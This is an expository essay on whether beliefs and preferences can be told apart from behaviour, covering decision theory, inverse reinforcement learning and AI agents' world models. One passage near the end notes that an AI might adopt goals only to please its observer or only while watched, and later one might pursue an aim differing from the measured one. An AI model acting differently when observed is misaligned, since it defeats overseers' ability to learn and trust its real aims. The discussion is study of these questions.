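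He adds that such a range may partly reflect a dislike of uncertainty, so it isn't a pure measure of belief. The result also doesn't help if someone maximises expected utility with a single set of probabilities, because under the same assumptions that person's choices are still compatible with any chance of rain strictly between 0% and 100%. Kosoy's formulas treat agents this way, as maximising expected utility with a single prior.

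### Knowing every preference

One possible explanation is that we can learn too little from choices alone. If we also knew how someone ranks things she can't choose, such as pieces of news, we might be able to work out her beliefs.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory that uses this kind of information. In his theory, a person ranks propositions by how much she would welcome the news that each is true. The desirability V(X) of a proposition X is the average desirability of the ways X could be true, weighted by how likely she thinks each is if X is true. The calculation about Karl and the seesaw used this formula. The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out when a ranking of propositions fits the formula, and how much the ranking reveals about a person's beliefs and preferences.

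Even a complete ranking of an agent's preferences doesn't reveal a unique set of probabilities. Suppose a job applicant is waiting for a letter, and we know how she ranks every piece of news about it. Two explanations fit the ranking equally well. She may be steady and consider all three possible answers equally likely, or she may be hopeful but dread rejection.

| News | Steady: probability | Steady: desirability | Hopeful: probability | Hopeful: desirability |
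| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offer | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| Waiting list | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Rejection | 1/3 | −1 | 1/6 | −2 |
| Offer or waiting list | 2/3 | 0.5 | 5/6 | 0.4 |
| Waiting list or rejection | 2/3 | −0.5 | 1/2 | −0.67 |
| Offer or rejection | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |

The desirabilities differ, but their order is the same in both columns. In general, we can replace P and V by

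P′(X) = P(X) · (c·V(X) + d) and V′(X) = (a·V(X) + b) / (c·V(X) + d).

The ranking stays the same as long as ad − bc > 0 and c·V(X) + d > 0 for every proposition X. If X is certain to be true, c·V(X) + d must equal 1 so that the new probabilities still add up to 1. The table uses a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1.

Knowing all these preferences narrows the range of possible probabilities. The chance of rain in the umbrella example could be anything between 0 and 1, whereas here the chance of an offer has to be below two thirds, and the chance of the waiting list has to be exactly one third. If desirabilities had no upper or lower limit, c would have to be zero and the probabilities would be unique. But probably nothing has unlimited value to a job applicant. Kosoy's utilities can have limits too, since in one version of her proposal they are discounted sums of rewards between 0 and 1.

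A helper can still misjudge what is best for the applicant when more than one pair of beliefs and preferences fits her choices. Suppose she is certain to end up on the waiting list if she does nothing, and the helper knows that an interview would give her a 60% chance of an offer and a 40% chance of rejection. If she is steady, the interview is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and she should go. If she dreads rejection, it is worth 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and she should stay at home.

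### From a theorem to a state of mind

*Representation theorems*, such as Savage's and Bolker's, show that we can represent someone whose preferences meet certain conditions as maximising expected utility. Some philosophers go further and take the probabilities and utilities in the representation to be the person's actual beliefs and desires.

Lyle Zynda objected that the same preferences can come from beliefs that aren't probabilities, combined with a different decision rule. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, construct such beliefs by replacing each probability p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 8, and 0 becomes −1. The new numbers break all the rules of probability, but they keep propositions in the same order. Someone with these beliefs could make all the same choices if her decision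 rule first converted the numbers back to probabilities.

Zynda concluded that such descriptions differ only as Celsius differs from Fahrenheit. On his view, the real facts about belief are the ones that all the descriptions share, such as that someone thinks rain is more likely than snow. Meacham and Weisberg think this discards too much, because we could no longer say that someone thinks rain is *much* more likely than snow, or that one person is more confident of rain than another. These facts help explain why most people would decide at once whether to stake a prize on two plus two being four or on some absurd claim, but would hesitate between two absurd claims. A draft paper, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, takes up Zynda's example and looks for a general test of when two representations say the same thing.

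Whatever the right test is, Ann and Beth differ in more than notation. Ann thinks it will probably stay dry and Beth thinks it will probably rain, so their beliefs differ even in the respects that Zynda counted as real.

Meacham and Weisberg's own objection is that a representation might be false. A cash machine behaves like a tireless bank teller, but it isn't one. In another of their examples, Sherlock Holmes is hit on the head and acquires all the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, but his preferences about what to do stay the same. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how, but he still acts to keep her safe. The theorem still assigns him his old beliefs and desires, because the assignment depends only on his preferences.

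Lewis would presumably deny that this story makes sense, because he thought a state that never leads someone to pursue money can't be a desire for money. Meacham and Weisberg expect this reply and ask what supports such a tight connection between preferences and states of mind.

They argue that it can't be evidence from psychology. People drive three miles to save ten cents a gallon on petrol, even though the extra driving costs more than they save. People cross town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not on a $2,295 computer. In experiments, people's choices repeatedly violate the conditions of Savage's theorem, and other theories predict those choices better than expected utility does. Beliefs also have effects that don't involve deliberate choice. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still leave the room rather than brush one off the desk.

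If we instead defined "belief" and "desire" as whatever numbers the theorem assigns, most people would have neither, because their preferences don't meet the theorem's conditions. Those who did have them would maximise expected utility automatically, so there would be no point in advising them to do so.

David Christensen proposed replacing the claim about what people's beliefs are with a claim about what they should prefer. On his view, someone who thinks one event more likely than another should prefer winning a given prize if the more likely event happens to winning it if the other does. Meacham and Weisberg reply that many sets of numbers meet this requirement, including some that aren't probabilities. The requirement can also fail when a prize's value depends on which event happens, which is called state-dependent utility. For example, someone who expects rain may reasonably prefer to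 win an ice cream if the sun shines.

In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) agrees that these theorems give no indication that the probabilities they construct must be the person's degrees of belief. He takes probabilities and utilities as given and works out what someone ought to prefer. This approach may be a better foundation for decision theory, but we can't use it to find out what someone believes.

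Kosoy's proposal doesn't need people to meet Savage's conditions, because it treats their failures as poor performance, like the chess player's blunders. But Holmes is a problem for her, as the lookup table was. Her score depends only on his policy, which hasn't changed, so she would still say that he wants to keep Irene Adler safe. That may well be the right answer for an AI deciding how to help him, if we think people's actions are a better guide to their wants than whatever else is in their heads. It is harder to defend if the score is meant to describe what is in his head.

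### Beliefs and goals in one object

Representation theorems start from a person's preferences, whereas Kosoy starts from behaviour. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) also start from behaviour in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, using a mathematical framework inspired by Dennett's work. They imagine a theorist who knows how a system, such as a robot, would respond to any series of inputs. The theorist wants to find every way of treating the robot as if it had beliefs and a goal.

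McGregor and colleagues combine the beliefs and the goal in what they call a *teleo-environment*, an imaginary world that receives the robot's actions and sends back sensor readings. At each step, it also produces a success or failure signal that the robot can't see. The imaginary world represents the robot's beliefs, and the signal represents its goal. An interpretation is permissible if no other policy would have a higher chance than the robot's of at least one success in that world. The imaginary world can be very different from the real one, because the robot may be badly mistaken.

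Every system has at least one permissible interpretation. For example, we can always suppose it believes that it is certain to succeed whatever it does, which makes all policies equally good.

We could also require an interpretation under which the system's policy is the *only* best one. McGregor and colleagues prove that such an interpretation exists for every deterministic system, meaning one that never acts at random, and for no others. If the system is deterministic, we can suppose it believes that any departure from its actual behaviour would make success impossible. If it sometimes acts at random, its policy is a mixture of deterministic ones. The mixture can be best only if each policy in it is equally good, so it can't be the only best policy.

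Even this stricter requirement doesn't separate agents from other things, because a clock that strikes on the hour meets it and a clever robot that sometimes breaks ties at random doesn't. A system may also have many such interpretations. In the older theorems, the alternatives are related by fairly simple transformations, like the one for Jeffrey's theory. McGregor and colleagues find no such limit here, and say that interpretations of the same system can differ greatly in character.

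Their account of how beliefs change over time shows how easily we can move something from a system's beliefs to its goals. Suppose a lost hiker wants to get word to the rescue service at least once. She has sent a radio message and thinks there is a 90% chance that the radio works. A second message would get through only if the first one did, so she should light a fire, which is her only way to signal if the radio is broken. From now on, she will behave exactly like someone who is certain that the radio is broken.

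McGregor and colleagues attribute this certainty to her because of how they update her beliefs. Their method, *value-laden filtering*, applies Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, but also assumes that she hasn't succeeded yet. They show that we can instead rewrite the goal so that a second success has no value, and then update by Bayes' rule alone. This second description also fits her behaviour, but in it she is still 90% confident that the radio works and doesn't care what happens if it does.

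The results change if we compare a system only with others that have similar limitations. Suppose a driver has to leave the motorway at the second exit, but can't remember at any exit whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. Tossing a coin at each exit gives him a one-in-four chance of taking the right one, which is the best he can do without a memory, so random behaviour can be the only best policy. McGregor and colleagues also show, for a version of this problem, that no interpretation of the driver updates by value-laden filtering.

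They acknowledge that their framework only identifies which interpretations are permissible, not which are better. They doubt it would often be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying that it believes it must act exactly as it does. They suspect that a way to rank interpretations will come from studying agents with limited memory and computing power.

### Searching for both at once

Kosoy's measure does rank interpretations, because it penalises those with long descriptions. An interpretation in which the agent believes any other behaviour would be disastrous therefore scores about zero.

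The difference between Ann and Beth is much easier to state. To get from Ann's description to Beth's, we raise the chance of rain from 30% to 60%, halve the value of what happens in the rain, and multiply the value of what happens in dry weather by 1.75. These changes leave every policy's expected utility the same, so the same programs do as well as the woman we are watching under both descriptions. The two scores can therefore differ only by the difference in the descriptions' lengths.

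Suppose Beth's description is 15 bits longer than Ann's, so that Ann's scores 60 and Beth's scores 45. Changing the programming language could shift this gap by more than 15 bits, so we can't conclude from it that the woman is like Ann.

The choice of language still matters here for highly intelligent agents, though Kosoy hoped it would stop mattering. If Ann's and Beth's descriptions both fitted an agent with a score of 50,000, one would score 50,000 and the other 49,985. The agent's intelligence raises both scores equally, so the gap stays at 15.

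The problem is quite general. We can always multiply the probabilities in the prior by some factors and divide the utilities by the same factors, provided that the new probabilities still sum to one. Since Kosoy's histories include the agent's own actions, the factors can even depend on what the agent does. Only the length of the new description counts against such exchanges, and that penalty rules out complicated exchanges but not simple ones like Beth's.

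The version of her measure that charges for computation does slightly better in some cases. It penalises a prior by how far it diverges from a standard one. Suppose the standard prior gives a 30% chance of rain. Changing this to 60% for one morning costs

0.3 · log₂(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 · log₂(0.7/0.4) ≈ 0.27 bits,

which is hardly anything. But if Beth misjudges a thousand separate mornings in the same way, the cost adds up to about 265 bits. Persistent mistakes about common events can therefore become expensive, while mistakes about rare or one-off events stay cheap. Many of the choices we would most want an AI's help with, such as whether to emigrate or have an operation, are of the second kind.

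A principle of charity like Lewis's would favour Ann if weather records supported her estimate. Kosoy's score takes such support into account only through the prior.

Kosoy might reply, as she did about ties between utility functions, that an AI doesn't have to know whether the woman is Ann or Beth as long as it serves her. If her policy is already the best possible, the AI can copy it, but if it is only the best she could manage with limited computing power, the AI might find a better one by using more.

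This reply works as long as the AI keeps the beliefs and the utilities together. The helper with the umbrella went wrong because it kept the woman's supposed utilities but replaced her beliefs. Suppose it instead starts from her beliefs and updates them on a satellite picture that is 7/9 as likely when rain is coming as when it isn't. For Ann, the chance of rain falls from 30% to 25%, so the umbrella has an expected gain of 2.5 and an expected loss of 1.5. For Beth, the chance falls from 60% to about 54%, so the expected gain is about 2.7 and the expected loss about 1.6. The helper packs the umbrella in both cases, so it doesn't need to know which woman it is helping.

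However, a helper that works this way also repeats her mistakes. If she is like Beth, and the chance of rain is really 25%, she would be better off without the umbrella, by about 1.4 on average. Her prior makes her expect rain too often, and one satellite picture isn't enough to correct it. To do better for her, the helper would have to know that she takes the umbrella because she is wrong about the weather, not because she hates getting wet.

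## What evidence could separate beliefs from preferences?

We could find out why the woman takes her umbrella by watching her in different circumstances. If her wants stay the same while the odds and options change, each new choice should rule out some explanations of the earlier ones.

### Choices in different environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much an experimenter could learn by designing the environments herself. Their agent moves among a fixed set of states, each with its own reward. The experimenter decides where each action leads and with what probability, then watches what the agent does.

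An observer inferring an agent's reward function can ignore differences of scale and zero point, which never affect behaviour. She does need to separate reward functions that recommend the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another. Suppose a mouse always takes the shortest path to corner x of a maze, passing corner y on the way. It may want only what is in x, or it may also like y. If the observer moves the walls so that y is four steps away and x is eleven, and the mouse settles for y, she learns that it likes y and roughly how much.

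An experimenter with complete control needs few experiments to measure an agent's rewards. She first has the agent choose one state from each of several pairs, which halves the number of candidates for the best state each time, and finds the worst state in the same way. She then offers the agent a choice between staying in another state and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 70% chance of the best state, the other state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. She can test all the states at once, so with 100 states about 20 experiments would give every reward to within 0.01.

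In a more realistic test, the experimenter could only build walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1, and the rest nothing. Amin and Singh tried many single mazes and many settings of Ng and Russell's method, and even the best combination misjudged the value of some square by more than 5. They did better by choosing each new maze to exclude as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that rewards can remain ambiguous in a single environment even when the person is helping the machine to learn them.

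Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, obtained a similar result for agents that choose better actions more often but not always. An example shows why one environment isn't enough for these agents either. A student walks to a café through the park on 73% of days, and otherwise takes the street to the library. If we know how random her choices are, we can convert this percentage into a difference in value, which here is 1:

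1 = (enjoyment of park − enjoyment of street) + 0.9 · (value of being at café − value of being at library).

The 0.9 is the weight she gives to the future. She may love the park (a difference of 1) and not care where she ends up. Or she may like the park only slightly (0.1) and prefer the café by 1, or dislike the park (−0.8) and prefer the café by 2. Cao and colleagues prove that, whatever values we choose for being in each state, exactly one reward function gives those values and the observed behaviour. They also note that a popular family of methods in effect assumes that all states have the same value. With such a method, we would conclude that the student loves the park.

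Now suppose roadworks divert both routes to the library, and she takes the park on 52.5% of days. The destinations no longer differ, so the remaining difference of 0.1 must come from the walk, which means she was going for the café. Cao and colleagues prove in their second theorem that two environments like this are enough to identify the whole reward function up to a constant, if they differ sufficiently in where actions lead or in how much the agent discounts the future. A single environment is sometimes enough if the agent has a known deadline and its rewards don't change over time, because its behaviour will change as the deadline approaches.

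The theorem requires the observer to know where every action leads, how much the agent discounts the future and how random its choices are. It also requires the agent to be right about its environment. If the student doesn't know about the roadworks, she will still take the park route on 73% of days, and we will wrongly conclude that she loves the park.

Amin and Singh's method has the same weakness. Suppose a mouse overestimates its chances in every gamble, treating a 60% chance of the best state as 80%. A state worth 0.8 to it will then appear to be worth 0.6. The experimenter wouldn't notice, because she only uses gambles between the best and worst states, and the mouse's choices among these are consistent. She also wouldn't notice if the mouse always chose what it liked least. She would infer the reverse of its preferences, since the reversed pairs from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument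 fit its behaviour in every environment as well as they fit it in one.

We can infer preferences from behaviour in varied environments if we already know the agent's beliefs and can rely on it to choose well. Sometimes we can set up a situation in which we know the beliefs. For example, we could put the woman with the umbrella in a garden where a sprinkler goes off if a ten-sided die shows 1, 2 or 3. Someone with Ann's tastes would take the umbrella at a 30% chance, and someone with Beth's wouldn't. But we have to assume that the woman trusts the die and minds the sprinkler as much as she minds rain.

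### What someone can see

People guess each other's beliefs and wants every day without running experiments, partly by noticing what someone can see. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) modelled this kind of guess, and *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) developed the model further. The model starts from a planner that chooses sensible routes given some beliefs and desires, then works backwards from an observed route to the beliefs, desires and perceptions that make it likely.

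In Baker and colleagues' best-known scene, a student leaves his office to get lunch. He can see a Korean food truck, but a building hides a second parking space. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Most people would say he wanted a third kind of food, Mexican, and hoped to find it behind the building. Participants watched scenes like this and judged what the student wanted and what he had expected to find. Baker and colleagues then compared these judgements with the model's.

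We can work out how much this walk reveals. Say Korean food is worth 6 to him and the detour costs him 1 whatever he finds. Looking round the corner makes sense if

(chance of a Mexican truck) × (value of Mexican food − 6) > 1.

If he thought the chance was 50%, Mexican food must be worth more than 8 to him, and if he thought it was 20%, it must be worth more than 11. So we can infer the order of his preferences from the walk, but we can't separate how much he wanted Mexican food from how likely he thought he was to get it, just as we can't separate the chance of rain from the cost of getting wet.

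We can use his line of sight to work out when his beliefs must have changed. He couldn't have known which truck was there until he reached the corner, when he almost certainly found out. His return to the Korean truck is therefore good evidence that he prefers it to the Lebanese one. This assumes that he noticed the truck in front of him and wasn't just walking for pleasure.

Later work has applied the approach to other evidence and other observers. *The Development of Joint Belief-Desire Inferences*, by Richardson, Baker and colleagues, says that the Bayesian model explains adults' inferences well and studies how the ability to infer beliefs and desires together develops. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, by Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), uses joint inference of goals, beliefs and plans to explain how people interpret statements about what others believe.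 However, success in these studies means agreeing with human observers. The student is a figure in an animation, so no fact about what he wanted could show the observers to be wrong.

### Ignorance and temptation

Baker and colleagues' walkers are sometimes ignorant but always plan sensibly. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, added a common human inconsistency. Many people would rather have $100 now than $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their minds. In the model, a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where a higher k means the agent discounts later rewards more steeply. If k is 1, tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 today, so the agent prefers $100 now. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44,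 so the agent prefers to wait for the larger sum.

A *naive* agent doesn't foresee that it will change its mind, while a *sophisticated* one does and plans around it. Evans and colleagues' program compares many combinations of utilities, initial beliefs, discount strength, randomness and agent type, using Bayes' rule to find which best explain an observed walk.

One walker takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but turns into a doughnut shop just before reaching it. Someone who had wanted doughnuts from the start would have gone to a closer branch of the same shop. A naive walker might set out for the café and end up in the doughnut shop, since the doughnuts become irresistible only when they are near. A second walker reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop, as a sophisticated walker would. But the longer route also passes a closed noodle shop, so perhaps this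 walker wanted noodles and didn't know the shop had closed.

In the first experiment, 120 people rated explanations of such walks, knowing that the walker had accurate information and having already seen the same walker go to the café twice. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the first walk and avoiding temptation highest for the second. In the next experiment, 31 people without this background explained a version of the first walk and 40 explained the second. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. So people can explain almost the same walk differently depending on what they assume about the walker's knowledge. The program ranked the same three kinds of explanation highest as people did.

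The third experiment tested whether people think someone can prefer what they choose less often. Fifty people saw a walker end up at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, taking the longer route to the café. The program gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the people agreed. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority, but the margin of error was 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. It still counts against the idea that people simply assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one.

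This approach could help with the coffee drinker who says she wants to stop. If she walks to work by a longer route that has no cafés, temptation becomes a better explanation for the days she gives in. However, the program can only find failings on the list its programmers gave it. It treats the longer route as a defence against temptation because the list includes temptation but not, say, a planner that reverses every aim.

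### When news helps

An observer who can talk to the second walker can run a simple test by telling him that the noodle shop has closed. If he then takes the short route to the café, he probably wanted noodles, and if he still takes the long one, he is probably avoiding doughnuts. The test works only if he believes her and the news doesn't change what he wants.

But news can't separate every pair of explanations. The satellite picture left Ann and Beth making the same choice, and so will any news whose meaning they agree on. Multiplying the probability of a state s by the value of an action a there gives the same result for Ann (p · u) as for Beth (p′ · u′). If the news has probability l(s) in state s, then

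p(s) · l(s) · u(s, a) = p′(s) · l(s) · u′(s, a),

so both explanations still recommend the same actions after the news. Even certainty doesn't help, since both women will take an umbrella if they know it is going to rain.

Giving the second walker news helped because we had seen him take only one walk, and the two explanations implied different behaviour on other walks. Kosoy's method starts from the walker's complete policy, so telling him something and watching his response can't add any information.

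### Time to think

Some of a person's best evidence comes from their own thinking. In a forum exchange with Paul Christiano, Kosoy described a sick man who has to choose between a conventional pill and a homeopathic one. He starts out 90% confident that homeopathy works better, but he has also seen the result of a controlled trial that favoured the conventional pill.

If he has to choose at once, he takes the homeopathic pill because he hasn't worked out that the trial bears on the question. If he has time to think, he sees the connection and takes the conventional one. If he is in a hurry nine times out of ten, counting his choices would suggest that he likes homeopathy, even though someone who simply liked homeopathic pills would have no reason to switch after thinking about a trial. If he wants whichever pill works, both choices make sense given what he has worked out at the time.

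Kosoy models thinking as ruling out impossible situations. Before the man has thought, he takes some of these seriously. In her simplified example, they include a world where the trial favours the conventional pill but homeopathy works better. She infers a utility function over all the situations he considers, then keeps only the part that covers the possible ones. His hurried choices mostly concern situations that this step discards, so his considered choices count for more.

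We have to infer the man's initial beliefs as well as his utility function. Kosoy's theory of how agents reason with limited computation describes only what happens in the long run, so it allows almost any beliefs before an agent has had time to think. We could therefore make any hurried choice fit any aim by choosing suitable initial beliefs. This is *overfitting*, where an explanation is so flexible that fitting the data is little evidence for it. Kosoy acknowledged that she had no conclusive answer, but she expected the right formula to strike a balance. She argued that an outside observer would find it natural to ascribe human values to humans without seeing anyone deliberate for an extremely long time.

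Christiano was doubtful, and gave the example of a committee whose members haven't yet found a good compromise. He couldn't see how to recover the compromise from their decisions so far, except by predicting how they would go on deliberating and running that process.

Kosoy's example also assumes that thinking improves the man's beliefs and doesn't change what he wants, but sometimes it does the opposite. A man with a lump in his neck may decide at once to see a doctor and then, because he is afraid, spend an hour finding reasons not to go. His hurried decision is better evidence of what he wants than his later reasoning.

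Giving someone time to think can separate explanations that news can't, if we make a further assumption. Suppose the weather records support a 25% chance of rain, and we assume that anyone who studies them for long enough will come to believe this. If the woman still takes her umbrella after studying them that long, she has Ann's tastes, and if she leaves it at home, she has Beth's. But this evidence about her tastes depends on our assumption about what she will come to believe, and that assumption is a form of Lewis's principle of charity.

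### Learning a person's biases

Researchers could try to learn someone's faults from data instead of listing them in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that behaviour alone isn't enough for this, but we may know what someone wants on some occasions. For example, we could give the weak chess player 200 puzzles and pay him for each bishop he traps. If he wants the money, we can learn how he plans from his mistakes. Then, assuming he has the same faults when nobody is paying him, we can ask what he must want in his ordinary games to play them as he does.

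Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well a machine could learn how a person plans. They used a *differentiable planner*, a planning program with many numbers that a computer can adjust gradually until the program's output matches the observed behaviour. Learning the planner could give better estimates of rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But a differentiable planner is only approximate, and using it instead of an exact one lost much more accuracy than learning gained. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, agents would need to combine learning from data with what we already know about human biases.

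That loss came from the quality of the planner, so better neural networks may have reduced it by now. But they can't remove the need for some assumption about what the person wants or how competent they are.

Knowing someone's bias can even make her preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards worth 1 and 4 lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so we can't infer from her choice which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the one she likes better. We still have to know that she is an optimist, or we might conclude that she doesn't mind falling into the hole.

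### Known goals and unknown beliefs

All these approaches treat wants as at least partly unknown. If an AI follows instructions, we can instead give it a goal and use its behaviour to find out what it believes. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this works for sufficiently capable agents. In that paper, a world model is a set of probabilities for what happens next when the agent takes each action in each state.

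Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens with some unknown probability on each push. We tell it either to press a red button and then get the door open at most 30 times in 100 pushes, or to press a green button and then get it open more than 30 times. A capable robot will press the button that gives it the better chance of success. We then repeat the instruction with other numbers in place of 30. If the robot switches buttons at around 45, the door must open about 45% of the time.

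The theorem applies to an agent that achieves every goal of up to n steps with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. If the true probability of some outcome is P, we can recover an estimate P̂ from the agent's policy with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. If the agent can manage goals of 1,001 steps, the bound falls to about 0.02. So if an agent succeeds at long tasks, its policy must contain accurate information about its world, whatever the agent's design and training. But Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only immediate results, even the best possible policy may contain no information about the probabilities.

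The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states and that its probabilities don't change over time. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, can see exactly which state it is in, and doesn't act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that can't see everything and to cases involving chance.

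Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. On average, the recovered probabilities were still close to the true ones, and they became closer as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

This theorem recovers facts about the world because it assumes that the agent succeeds. A variant by Richens and colleagues matters more for separating beliefs from preferences. It assumes instead that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own world model. The same method then recovers that model, even if it is wrong. This requires much less than Savage's theorem, because it is enough to know what the agent does for each goal and that it plans almost optimally given its beliefs.

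In principle, an observer could now give the agent goals to find out what it believes, then use those beliefs to infer what it wants when nobody is instructing it. But she would have to assume that the agent adopts the goals she gives it, and that it uses the same beliefs with and without instructions. The first assumption fails if the agent follows instructions only to please her or only while she is watching, because it then has another aim that affects its choices. With people, she could offer payment instead of instructions, but she could not make them care about just one thing for the length of an experiment.

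### Predicting choices under new conditions

Even if we know what an agent wants, its past choices may not reveal what it believes about situations it hasn't met. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of an AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. It wants as many patients as possible to recover, and it knows how well each treatment works on ordinary patients. We then use it for patients who also take a second drug that improves their blood pressure.

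The AI has seen how people with naturally good blood pressure respond. These people may differ from the new patients in other ways, such as how much they exercise, so the AI could have either of two sets of beliefs about what happens when a drug improves someone's blood pressure.

| Treatment | Recovery in ordinary patients | Recovery with the second drug, first set of beliefs | Recovery with the second drug, second set of beliefs |
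| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The AI will choose B for the new patients if it has the first set of beliefs, and A if it has the second. The two sets are the same for everything that happened with ordinary patients, so we can't tell which one it has from the behaviour we have seen.

Bellot and colleagues work out how far such beliefs can vary. They assume that the AI maximises expected utility, has a model of causes and effects, and is right about the effects of its decisions where we have observed it. They also assume that we can measure what it is trying to achieve. In the example, the AI might believe that B's recovery rate for the new patients is anything from 40 points lower than A's to 80 points higher. If we observe an AI in several environments where it knows the effects of its decisions, the range narrows, and we can sometimes rule out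 certain choices. If the AI learns only that something about the patients has changed, but not how, we can't use its past behaviour to rule out any choice.

They also consider an AI that has learned to pursue something slightly different from what we measure. Suppose there is at least a 90% chance that it counts a patient as healthy whenever our test does. The range in the example then widens to run from 64 points lower to 82 points higher. If we assume nothing about how its aim relates to our measure, its choices so far place no limit on what it might prefer for the new patients. Kosoy's method has to handle this last case, and it can give an answer only because it penalises complicated aims and priors.

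### Looking inside

An engineer who can inspect an agent's inner workings has evidence beyond its choices. Researchers who study neural networks often train a *probe*, a small program that reads a network's internal activity and predicts some fact from it, such as where the pieces are on a game board. They may then alter the activity and see whether the network plays as though the pieces had moved.

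Richens and colleagues note that probes could find knowledge that their own method misses. For example, a robot may have an accurate model of its world but plan so badly that its choices don't show it. They also have two reservations. If a probe has learned to work out the board for itself, it may be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network or the probe. And requiring the network to respond sensibly when we alter its activity may already assume that it has the kind of model we are trying to find. There is also no agreement on what a world model is. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term surprisingly ambiguous, and observes that one can regard even a policy as implicitly containing such a model.

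To separate beliefs from preferences, we would also have to know which internal state is the belief. Suppose a scan of the woman with the umbrella finds a signal that rises with the chance of rain and reads 3.0 this morning. The signal may represent her expected gain from the umbrella, which is 0.3 × 10 for Ann and 0.6 × 5 for Beth. It would then read 3.0 for both, and we would learn no more from the scan than from her choice.

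We could look for a signal in her brain that behaves as a belief about rain should. It should change when she sees the forecast but not when she puts on an expensive suit, and it should affect whether she bets on rain or hangs out the washing, as well as whether she takes the umbrella. A second signal, for her preference, should change with the suit but not with the forecast. If we found both, we could read off her estimate of the chance of rain. Kosoy's score doesn't use such signals, but an engineer working with a digitised brain could use them to choose the prior before looking for the utility function.

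An agent may not have separate signals for belief and preference. A simple machine that only decides whether to take an umbrella might store just the product of the two, leaving no separate belief for a scan to find. A person may have too many candidates for a belief. Someone who knows that cockroaches are harmless may still run from one, so one state controls what she says about cockroaches and another controls whether she runs. If we take the first to be her belief, running away is a mistake, and a helper should encourage her to stay. If we take the second, she is avoiding what she believes to be a danger, and the helper should help her get away.

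## What happens when such attributions are tried on artificial agents?

Nobody can compute Kosoy's measures exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does as well as an agent. Researchers have instead tried simpler measures on artificial agents, which are easier to test than people because the researcher often built in the goal and can check the answer against it. But the simpler measures differ from Kosoy's, and some would imply a different aim for the weak chess player.

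### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, asked when we should describe a moving object as pursuing a goal rather than as reacting to its surroundings. In their terms, an object that pursues a goal is an *agent* and one that merely reacts is a *device*. They start from even odds, so Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [ P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device) ].

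In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If it is a device, its next move depends only on its last move and on what is in the square ahead. There are 24 possible combinations of these, and about 280 trillion fixed rules for responding to them. If it is an agent, its goal is to reach one of the four balloons. At each step it takes a best move towards that balloon with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, where ε can take any value from 0 to 1.

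Suppose the triangle takes 20 steps, and each is the only best step towards the red balloon. Averaged over all values of ε, an agent that wants the red balloon has a 1 in 21 chance of doing this. The chance that it wants the red one is 1 in 4, so the probability of the path is about 1 in 84. Random moves would produce the same path about once in a trillion tries.

The table shows how many bits it takes to record some of the paths under each hypothesis. Every bit of difference doubles the odds in favour of the hypothesis that needs fewer bits.

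| Path | Bits if a device | Bits if an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 121 | 104 |
| Follows the walls | 29 | 66 |
| Heads one way, then turns back for the green balloon | 93 | 133 |
| Makes 100 random moves | 204 | 208 |

(Converted from natural logarithms and rounded.)

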